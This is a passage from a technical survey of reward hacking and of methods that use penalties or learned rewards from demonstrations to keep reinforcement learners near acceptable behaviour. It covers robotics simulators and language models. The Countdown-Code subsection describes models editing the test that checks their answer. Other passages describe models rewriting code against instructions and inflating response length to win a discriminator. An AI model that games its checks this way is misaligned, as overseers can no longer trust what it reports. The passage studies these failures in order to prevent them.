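Laidlaw and colleagues show that an action-level penalty can fail for any divergence in the family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function that scales it. For each combination, they construct a task where some policy improves the penalised proxy objective while lowering the true return.

Their construction has four states:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Base policy's share of time |
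|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 37.5% |
| B | −1 | −1 | 37.5% |
| C | +1 | −1 | 12.5% |
| D | −1 | +1 | 12.5% |

These shares are for a correlation of 0.5. The only possible move is from C to D. With γ = 0.99, the base policy has a 1% chance of making this move at each step. A learner that raises the chance to 2% spends 8.3% of its time in C and 16.7% in D. Its proxy return rises by 0.083 and its true return falls by the same amount.

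The average action KL is only 0.0003 nats, so a KL penalty prevents this change only if its weight exceeds about 250. With γ = 0.999 and probabilities ten times smaller, the weight would have to exceed about 2,600. No fixed weight is therefore enough for every task, and raising the weight also suppresses harmless changes in behaviour.

The occupancy penalty outweighs the gain from the change at both horizons. At γ = 0.99, the chi-squared divergence between the state distributions is 0.028, and the penalised objective is 0.083 − 0.866 × 0.166 = −0.061. The bound then limits the loss of true return to 0.12, and the actual loss is 0.083.

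### How ORPO computes the penalty

Action-level penalties are easy to calculate because both policies report their action probabilities. Occupancy measures have no such formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate their ratio with a discriminator, as GAIL does. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). It repeats four steps:

1. Record runs of the current policy and of the base policy.
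2. Train the discriminator to tell them apart. Its ideal output is ln(d_π/d_base).
3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence as the average of d_π/d_base − 1 over the current policy's runs.
4. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward and improve the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The penalty comes from differentiating the objective. Since χ² = Σ d_π²/d_base − 1, its derivative with respect to d_π is 2d_π/d_base, and the square root contributes a factor of 1/(2√χ²). The adjusted reward is

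R̃(s, a) − (λ/√χ²) × d_π(s, a)/d_base(s, a)

For the two drivers' state distributions, this penalty is 3.6λ for each step the learner spends in the ditch and 0.07λ for each step on the road. An action-level KL penalty is 3.9 times its weight for the swerve and zero afterwards.

The discriminator's output goes through an exponential function, so small errors can become very large penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues limit the size of the penalty and discard the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate the divergence. Without the limit, training ended in numerical errors, but making it ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. The limit departs from the theory, in which the penalty must grow without bound in states the base policy almost never visits.

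### Results in four simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO on the traffic and insulin simulators and on two other tasks. In one, a policy sets lockdown rules during a simulated pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the rules' political downsides. In the other, a robot in a small gridworld waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered.

None of these tasks used a human expert as the base policy. The traffic policy imitated a standard mathematical model of human driving, and the insulin policy imitated a controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. The pandemic policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used. For the tomato task, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time. The results therefore concern closeness to acceptable behaviour, which may not be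 expert behaviour.

The table gives the median true return over five runs, using the best penalty weight tested for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
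| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The difference is clearest in the insulin task. Action-level penalties prevented the disaster, but the resulting policies were no better than the base policy. The state-action chi-squared penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

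Occupancy penalties did less well in traffic. The action-level penalties closed about 70% of the gap there, while the state-only chi-squared penalty closed only 7%. The state-only KL penalty was unreliable. Its median was good, but the standard deviation over the five runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have failed badly. State-only penalties have a guarantee only if neither reward depends on the action. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists acceleration among the terms of both traffic rewards, which may explain the poor result.

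In the pandemic task, the best penalty closed only 21% of the gap, and KL did better than chi-squared when the penalty covered states alone. In the tomato task, the policies trained with the two chi-squared occupancy penalties beat the one trained on the true reward, so the last row is not a real upper limit.

Results depend heavily on the penalty weight. In the insulin task, the state-action chi-squared penalty gave −47.5 at its best weight and −113.3 at five times that weight. A stronger penalty should have kept the result near −72.6, the score of the base policy from which training started, so the approximations probably failed. In three of the four tasks, the best weight for this penalty was 0.2σ_R̃, which the theorem prescribes only if the correlation is about 0.98. For a weaker correlation, the guarantee requires a heavier penalty than the one that worked best.

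Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each best weight by looking at the true return. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can do this in practice, because the true reward is unknown during training.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues define correlation in the same way but optimise a different objective. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return over these rewards. This is a max-min problem in which an adversary picks the reward after seeing the policy.

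The adversary's best choice has a formula. Rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let m be its average under the learner. Every candidate reward, rescaled in the same way, is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a part uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes rm to the learner's return. The adversary controls the rest, and makes it as low as possible in the places the learner visits more than the base policy does. How much damage this can do depends on how far the learner has moved. Of the total squared movement χ², an amount m² lies in the direction of the proxy, where the adversary has no freedom. The worst-case return is therefore

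rm − √(1 − r²) × √(χ²(d_π‖d_base) − m²)

In the four-state example, this gives −0.083, exactly the true loss, whereas the earlier bound gives −0.12. The formula also penalises weak proxies more heavily. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy return is √(1 − r²)/r instead of √(1 − r²), or 3.2 instead of 0.95 when r = 0.3. As in ORPO, the guarantee requires the learner to stay within the states and actions that the base policy visits, because the adversary can make the reward arbitrarily low anywhere else.

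Some of the rewards in this set are absurd, and guarding against them can make a policy too cautious. A second version allows only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. The designer can then see from the adversary's chosen weights which features the policy is neglecting. This version lost some of its advantage in tests where the true reward contained features that were missing during training.

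Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO updated its discriminator only a few times per round, so the discriminator underestimated how unusual some states were and the policy kept visiting them. Training the discriminator for longer improved ORPO's worst-case returns without changing its objective. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the estimated ratio shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) with n samples. If it shrinks no faster, halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

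Across five environments, the max-min policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO and similar true returns. The worst-case result is weak evidence, because the max-min method directly optimises that return. The evaluation also excluded runs that reached states or actions the base policy never visits, and reported their frequency separately. A more independent test used 1,000 random feature weightings at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the first max-min version had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

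The designer still has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept those with the best worst-case return, r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for insulin. They say no principled method exists for finding the best value.

### When no penalty weight works

A penalty can prevent reward hacking and still be useless if it also prevents the behaviour the designer wants. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four gridworlds. They compared three policies in each: a base policy trained in a safe version of the task where hacking was impossible, a hacking policy trained on the proxy, and an intended policy trained on the true reward. They then asked whether any penalty weight λ would give the intended policy the highest score on

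proxy return − λ × distance from the base policy

Write J for the three proxy returns and D for the distances from the base policy. The intended policy beats the base policy only if

λ < (J_intended − J_base) / D_intended

If the hacking policy is further from the base policy than the intended one is, the intended policy beats it only if

λ > (J_hacking − J_intended) / (D_hacking − D_intended)

Suppose the base policy has a proxy return of 1, the intended policy has a return of 3 at a distance of 2 from the base policy, and the hack has a return of 10 at a distance of 4. The intended policy scores higher than the base policy only if the penalty weight is below 1, and higher than the hack only if the weight is above 3.5, so no weight works. No weight can work either if the hack earns more proxy reward than the intended policy and is no further from the base policy.

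Opryshko and colleagues derived stochastic policies from the learned action values in two ways. Soft-Q policies choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, while epsilon-greedy policies take the highest-valued action but have a 5% chance of acting at random. The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which at least one weight worked.

| Policies and distance | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
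|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q, root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft-Q, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

For soft-Q policies, no weight worked in three of the four gridworlds, including a version of the tomato task. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, ORPO raised the true return from 5.86 to 9.17. The base policies probably explain much of the difference. ORPO's base policy was trained on the true reward, with some random actions added, so it was already close to the intended behaviour and the learner could improve by making fewer random moves. Opryshko and colleagues' base policy was trained in a different version of the task and transferred imperfectly to the one that allowed hacking.

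The tests also measured different things. Opryshko and colleagues ranked three fixed policies without training any on the penalised objective. ORPO searches among all policies, and it can find one that improves on the base policy without being the best under the true reward. A weight that fails the ranking test may therefore still give a useful result, and one that passes may still favour another hack that was not among the three policies. The objection is consistent with the chi-squared theorem, which guarantees only that the best penalised policy is no worse than the base policy.

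Opryshko and colleagues propose a method in which the designer supplies initial data free of hacking instead of a base policy. Whenever a new experience has an unexpected reward, the program trains two copies of the learner, one with that experience and one without it. It discards the experience if the first copy scores worse by the rewards and values learned so far. The method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks. Without the initial data, however, it did no better than ordinary training in the box-moving task. The tomato task also required a model of the environment that was unaffected by the false appearance of watered plants.

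### Staying close to an imitation of the expert

When the base policy is a clone of the expert, a learner can be close to the clone but far from the expert. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that KL divergence, unlike distance, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the expert never swerves, but a clone trained on finite data can't rule swerving out and gives it a probability of 0.001. The expert's KL divergence from the clone is then only 0.001 nats per step, so the clone is a good imitation. A learner that behaves exactly like the clone has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the expert.

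Occupancy penalties have the same weakness. The learner who swerves with probability 0.05 has a chi-squared divergence of 6.7 from this clone's state distribution, but an infinite divergence from the state distribution of an expert who never enters the ditch. The designer could train the discriminator on the expert's recordings instead, but the discriminator might then treat harmless states as forbidden because they are missing from the recordings.

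Cohen and colleagues argue that better imitation may not solve the problem. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the expert's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the expert, another makes the same predictions until some new kind of event, then switches to maximising the proxy reward. Because both fit the past data equally well, a switch that adds 20 bits to the program leaves the second with about a millionth of the first one's weight. A learner can then follow the switched behaviour for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

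More data helps only by making simple new events rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A safe KL limit can therefore rise only extremely slowly as the amount of data grows.

They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral as the base policy. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and the reward was a small classifier's score for how positive those replies were. The design of the policy network limited its KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student replied with silence, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral itself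 predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently.

If the real source of such conversations were within 10 nats of this behaviour, at least about one in 22,000 of them would have to look like this, which Cohen and colleagues find implausible. Another language model judged the base policy's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the total limit, the 20-nat teacher was silent even more often, so a low average divergence per token is not reassuring.

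The experiment shows that a learner can find a simple behaviour to which the imitator assigns a low but nonzero probability, and make it permanent. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the ideal imitator is impossible to compute and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

The penalty for departing from the base policy depends on which divergence is used. If a learner always does something that the base policy does in one run out of 22,000, the KL divergence between their runs is about 10 and the chi-squared divergence is about 22,000. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages the switch far more strongly, though it still measures distance from the imitator rather than from the expert. Total variation distance would be a poor choice, because a limit of 0.05 allows a disastrous action 5% of the time even if the base policy never takes it. Cohen and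 colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions that are best for the proxy reward become more likely, even when the base policy is the expert itself.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the expert gives it. Suppose three plausible models give swerving probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and otherwise keep the lane. The pessimistic imitator then swerves with probability 0, keeps the lane with probability 0.998, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.002. If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does. A policy's KL divergence from the expert is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the expert.

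The learner may have to ask for help often at first, but the probability of asking tends to zero over time. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such an imitator. Several separately trained clones, like the five in DRIL, could approximate the set of plausible models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this approximation where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the clones cover every important possibility.

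## Rewards learned from demonstrations for language models

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a language model on demonstrations, is behavioural cloning applied to text. Researchers can also learn a reward from the demonstrations and use it to train the model on its own responses. Four recent methods do this with a discriminator, as GAIL does for simulated robots. Their experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

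### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The terms from control tasks translate as follows:

| Control task | Text generation |
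|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition | The token joins the end of the text, with certainty |
| Demonstration | A prompt with an expert's response |
| Occupancy measure | The distribution of whole responses |

The last row holds because a language model only adds tokens to the text. Unlike the position of a car in a ditch, a text contains its whole history, so only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Two models that produce the same distribution of whole responses therefore reach any given partial text equally often, and the converse is also true.

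Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The KL divergence between two models' responses is the sum of the KL divergences between their next-token probabilities, averaged over the texts that the first model writes:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(· | text before token t) ‖ π₀(· | text before token t) ) ]

This is why, for text, a KL penalty on actions is the same as one on occupancy, as long as the penalty sums over tokens instead of averaging over them.

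It is often simpler to treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. With a reward r(x, y) for the response and a KL penalty of weight β for departing from a base policy π₀, Zeng and colleagues give the best policy as

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum entropy model again, except that it starts from the base policy's probabilities instead of treating all responses alike. A learner could again choose the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, but nobody can compute Z(x) directly, because it sums over every possible response. The methods below therefore alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy.

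As in control tasks, the demonstrations don't fully determine the reward. For text, potential shaping can move reward from one token to another, which makes it harder to learn which step of an argument was good.

### What tools and other people change

A model that searches the web, runs programs or talks to a user receives text that it did not write. This makes the transitions random, because the same question to a user can get different answers. If tools and users respond to the same transcript with the same probabilities whichever model they deal with, those probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two models' transcript probabilities. The KL divergence between whole transcripts is therefore still the sum over the tokens that the model writes.

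When a language model uses tools, the transcript doesn't capture the whole state. If a command deletes a file, the file stays deleted whether or not the text mentions it again. Differently worded commands can also have the same effect, so penalizing differences from the expert's transcripts punishes harmless changes of wording, while penalizing differences in the resulting files would not. The model can sometimes undo a mistake, for example by restoring the file, but it has to run commands to learn how, because recordings of an expert don't show what other commands would have returned.

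A discriminator that reads such transcripts could also identify the expert's recordings by old dates or search results, which are unrelated to skill. The experiments below avoid these problems because the model writes one response to each prompt, without calling tools or waiting for replies.

### VARL: a verifiable reward times a discriminator

For some tasks, a program can check the result, for example by running tests on a piece of code. Such a verifiable reward covers only part of what people want. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, give the example of a bug fix that replaces an entire function. It passes the tests, but it is of little use to a programmer who no longer recognises the code. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), gives a response the reward

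reward = correct × D(φ(y), x)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The function φ, called the feature map, selects what the discriminator sees of the response. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that these features come from a demonstration. A wrong response earns nothing, however human it looks.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the language model with a classifier in place of its usual output. Damani and colleagues train it only on demonstrations and on responses that pass the check, so it learns how correct responses differ from the expert's instead of relying on the easier distinction between right and wrong. They train the policy with GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt, here eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

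For an ideal discriminator, the expected reward for a prompt is

pass rate × ( ½ − Δ/4 )

where Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence between the features of the demonstrations and those of the correct responses. With ρ and π for these two distributions, Δ = Σ (ρ − π)²/(ρ + π), which lies between 0 and 2. When correct responses look exactly like the demonstrations, D is ½ everywhere and each earns ½. AIRL's reward, ln(D/(1 − D)), would not work here. Its average is minus a KL divergence, so it is negative until the match is perfect, and a higher pass rate would lower the total.

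Damani and colleagues add safeguards against the instability of adversarial training. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps. After that, half of the model responses it trains on are recent, and the other half are sampled at random from all correct responses so far. Its training pauses whenever its accuracy on the latest responses reaches 80%.

### Bug fixes and stories

In the first experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters repaired Python programs from programming competitions. The demonstrations were 22,000 fixes by human programmers, and φ removed the model's reasoning so that the discriminator received only the problem, the faulty program and the repaired one. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all tests from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote programs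 from scratch despite instructions not to in its prompt.

Fine-tuning on the demonstrations produced small edits but little gain in accuracy, and so did training on the discriminator's output alone. The second result shows that the discriminator had not learned to recognise a correct program, so it contributed the style of the fix while correctness came from the tests.

The second experiment used 25,000 stories people wrote in response to Reddit prompts. No program can check a story, so another language model compared each generated story with the human one, and the generated story counted as "correct" if it won. A different, stronger model judged the final stories. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%.

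Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much more uniform stories. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost no human stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human distribution on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. The discriminator corrects this kind of uniformity because a tone that the model uses five times as often as people do is good evidence that the model wrote the story.

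### Reward hacking in Countdown-Code

The third experiment tests whether demonstrations can prevent reward hacking. In Countdown-Code, a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it, and is instructed to leave the test unchanged. The proxy reward runs the solution against the returned test, so a model can get this reward by rewriting the test. The true reward uses the original test. Another language model, o4-mini, wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained this hack.

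VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the true reward. With the proxy reward alone, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. Damani and colleagues then tried the usual remedy, a KL penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. At penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, the model hacked the reward more than 96% of the time, compared with 1% for VARL.

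Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them can favor hacks. Suppose honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, and the discriminator gives hacks 0 and everything else ½. If the rewards were added, a hack would earn 1 and an honest attempt would average 0.8. If they were multiplied, a hack would earn 0 and an honest attempt would average 0.15. In the experiments, adding the rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for bug fixing but did much worse on Countdown-Code.

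### Why the KL penalty did so little

Damani and colleagues argue that the KL penalty fails because it acts on tokens, while hacking is a property of the whole response. A hacked response may share most of its tokens with an honest one and so have a low KL divergence. But the token divergences add up to the divergence of the whole response, so a penalty on whole responses with the same weight would have been exactly as weak. The shared tokens add nothing to the penalty, and the few tokens that start the hack account for all of it.

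A simpler explanation is that the KL penalty for hacking was small because the base policy already hacked sometimes. Suppose that on every puzzle the fine-tuned model hacks 10% of the time, solves the puzzle honestly 20% of the time and fails otherwise. A policy that always hacks, using the same hacks in the same proportions, has a KL divergence from the fine-tuned model of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, while the reward for passing the test is 1.

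| Policy | Proxy reward | KL, in nats | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Always hacks | 1 | 2.30 | 0.977 |
| Always solves the puzzle | 1 | 1.61 | 0.984 |
| Hacks a third of the time, otherwise solves | 1 | 1.20 | 0.988 |

The last row shows the best possible policy under this objective, but always hacking scores only 0.011 less. Hacking is also easier to learn, since the same trick works on every puzzle. The result hardly depends on the assumption that the fine-tuned model hacks 10% of the time. If it hacked 1% of the time, the penalty for always hacking would be 0.046.

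A heavier penalty would not solve the problem either, because the base policy itself sometimes hacks. Hacks and honest solutions earn the same proxy reward, so the best policy multiplies their base probabilities by the same factor and keeps them in the base policy's ratio, here one to two, whatever the penalty's weight. ORPO's penalty, the square root of the chi-squared divergence, would be 3 for always hacking and 2 for always solving, so it would hardly do more to favor honest solutions.

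VARL's discriminator can separate hacks from honest solutions because it gives them different rewards. But matching the demonstrations would lead to about 10% hacking rather than 1%. Let h be the share of hacks among passing responses, and suppose the discriminator treats all hacks alike. The ideal discriminator then gives a hack 0.1/(0.1 + h) and an honest solution 0.9/(1.9 − h). If every passing response is a hack, these values are 0.09 and 1, so training reduces hacking. At h = 0.1, both are ½. At h = 0.01, they are 0.91 and 0.48, which should make hacking more common again.

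The stored responses may explain the difference. Hacking rose briefly around step 30 of training, and the discriminator kept training on some of those responses afterwards. If hacks make up 30% of the responses in its training data, a hack gets a reward of 0.25 and an honest solution gets 0.56, even when the policy has stopped hacking. The model's hacks may also have looked different from o4-mini's, which would make them easy to detect. Training lasted only about 117 steps, so hacking might have returned later. Damani and colleagues say that VARL will not always prevent reward hacking and that it needs demonstrations of good behaviour. If most experts hacked, the discriminator would reward hacking.

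### PARED: a reward from eight features

Many tasks have no verifiable reward. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn a reward from demonstrations alone and keep it simple enough to inspect. They use an expert's responses to produce a new reward for training, rather than reconstructing the reward of an already trained model.

Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), represents each response with eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five describe the mix of topics, and one is the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, and the reward is ln D. The discriminator does no better than chance exactly when the averages of all these terms are the same for the policy's responses and the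 demonstrations. PARED therefore extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching from averages to spreads and correlations. The policy is trained with a KL penalty, and the discriminator is refitted on recent responses during training.

The expert was the language model GPT-5.1, which answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a separate discriminator for each audience but trained a single policy for both. Another language model compared the trained policy's responses with the original model's, judging each pair in both orders. The win rates exclude pairs for which its preference changed with the order.

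| Training | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then the two scores as reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

The preference training used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward, with the expert's response as preferred and a saved model response as rejected. In the third row, the reward was the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. This made the fine-tuned Qwen model worse, which supports learning the feature weights from the demonstrations. On Gemma, however, the average beat PARED by 14 points, so PARED's advantage depends on the model.

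PARED was weaker as a replacement for fine-tuning. Starting from the original Qwen model, it reached 72.1%, compared with 79.0% for fine-tuning. With only 500 demonstrations, however, it outperformed fine-tuning, 64.6% to 57.9%, and combining the two reached 65.5%.

Fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's win rate even though its outputs matched the demonstrations less closely overall. The distance between the model's feature distribution and that of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. Some features moved closer, but others, including length, moved further away. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the higher win rate may reflect the judge's preference for a certain style or length. The result shows that the learned reward was useful for training, but not that it made the model more like the expert.

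They also used the reward to choose among 16 responses by a larger model. Given a random expert response and a random model response, the discriminators ranked the expert's higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But the chosen response beat another random one in only 58% of decided comparisons, and the 54% for adults was not clearly better than chance. The discriminator can use any difference between the expert and a model to tell them apart, whereas all 16 candidates came from the same model and resembled one another.

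### RARO: comparing answers in pairs

Fine-tuning is difficult when a model should reason before it answers but the demonstrations contain only answers. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so computing the answer's probability requires an intractable sum over all of them. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this sum by learning a reward for the answer and training the model to find reasoning that leads to high-reward answers.

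RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) replaces the discriminator with a critic that is given a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. The same language model serves as both policy and critic. The critic writes out its reasoning, then either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for picking correctly and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie unless its chance of being right is above 55%. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

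Once the policy matched the expert, a critic that saw one answer at a time could only guess, and its guesses would add noise to the policy's reward. Letting the critic declare a tie gives a steady reward instead. In training on mathematics problems, the critic eventually declared a tie about 70% of the time.

| Task and model size | Original model | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with a verifier |
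|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

In this version of Countdown, the task is to reach 24 with four numbers, and there is no test file to edit. DeepMath is a collection of varied math problems. The poetry figures are win rates against published poems, judged by GPT-5. On Countdown, the policy learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack, which the fine-tuned model did not do.

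RARO needs no program that checks answers, but the mathematics demonstrations supply a correct answer to every training problem. The critic can compare the policy's short answer with the expert's and output a tie if they agree, so it has to determine which is right only when they differ. This makes the critic quite close to a verifier on these tasks, and the poetry result is better evidence that the method works without a verifier. In the poetry experiment, the rewards oscillated during training, although the quality of the poems rose overall.

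Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a small model that scored 41.3% on DeepMath with the full method. Without old answers in the critic's training data, the score fell to 35.4%, because the policy could cycle through tricks that the critic no longer detected. Without reasoning, the critic labeled every comparison a tie, and the score fell to 35.9%. Having the critic judge answers individually gave 36.9%, and removing the tie option gave 38.6%.

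The trained critic also helped select answers, raising the larger model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4% in a knockout tournament among 16 answers. The gain is much clearer than PARED's, probably because answers to a mathematics problem differ more in quality and the critic can work through the problem before choosing.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

The other methods give one reward to a whole response. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also want to identify where the reasoning goes wrong. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a discriminator to output a probability after each token, then converts that probability into AIRL's reward. They compare three versions that score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last token.

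During training, the version that scores every token averages those scores over the response, compares the average with those of other responses to the same question, and applies the result equally to all tokens. The per-token scores are therefore more useful for diagnosis than for learning.

Scoring every token was also the least stable choice. On school mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 70.1% accuracy with fine-tuning. With R-AIRL, its accuracy was 85.8% when the discriminator scored the last token, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth token and 38.4% when it scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues blame this on noise from the discriminator's many small errors. Across three models and three sets of questions, the best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases.

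Using the rewards to choose among 16 responses helped in 26 of 27 tests. The largest gain, 17 points, was for the model that had reached only 38.4%, so this gain partly made up for its poor training.

To test whether the reward could be used to locate mistakes, the researchers inserted one wrong number or operator into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With a score for every token, the drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The test was favourable because the discriminator had been trained on similar errors. Since the demonstrations don't determine how the reward is divided among tokens, this ability comes from training on partial solutions with inserted errors rather than from imitation.

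### Keeping the discriminator from judging style alone

A discriminator can pick up on as many irrelevant cues in text as in the robot arm's camera images. If one writer uses more headings, the policy may learn to imitate the headings instead of the content. Style was part of the aim in VARL's bug fixes, but it is mostly a distraction in reasoning and advice.

PARED's classifiers relied partly on which model had written the text. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the expert instructions and one without, ranking accuracy fell from 87.5% to 67.6%, where chance is 50%. Much of the original accuracy therefore probably reflected differences between two language models rather than the qualities the instructions specified.

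Length is the most common shortcut. When Damani and colleagues gave VARL's discriminator the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then swung widely during training, and the judge's ratings fell. In the main experiment, the discriminator instead read another language model's short description of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. Training was steadier and the ratings were higher.

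PARED's named features made a similar fault easy to trace. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator before reinforcement learning and then left it unchanged. For adults, its formula included 2.57 times the length plus 2.75 times the length squared, with length in units of 2,048 tokens. Ignoring interactions with other features, increasing a response's length from 532 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the discriminator's odds that an expert wrote it by about 11. The policy learned to write longer responses, and their average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator ranked the policy's response above the expert's in 92% of pairs.

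Refitting the discriminator during training stopped this, because it soon came to associate long responses with the policy. The average length stayed near 650 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8% instead of 58.1%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, giving win rates of 84.6% with refitting and 83.7% without. Unlike removing a feature, refitting can counter shortcuts the designer hasn't noticed, as long as the features capture them.

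R-AIRL changes the labels instead of the features. A model response counts as a good example if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and an expert response with inserted errors counts as a bad one. The good and bad examples then both include responses from the model and the expert, so recognising the writer is not enough to tell them apart. In a test with a smaller model, labelling responses by writer gave 31% accuracy on school mathematics, and labelling them by agreement with the expert's answer gave 56%. Including the expert responses with errors hardly changed accuracy, but it lowered the correlation between reward and format from 0.28 to 0.11.

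| Method | What the discriminator reads | Protection against judging style |
|---|---|---|
| VARL | Selected features of correct responses | The feature map, and no reward for wrong responses |
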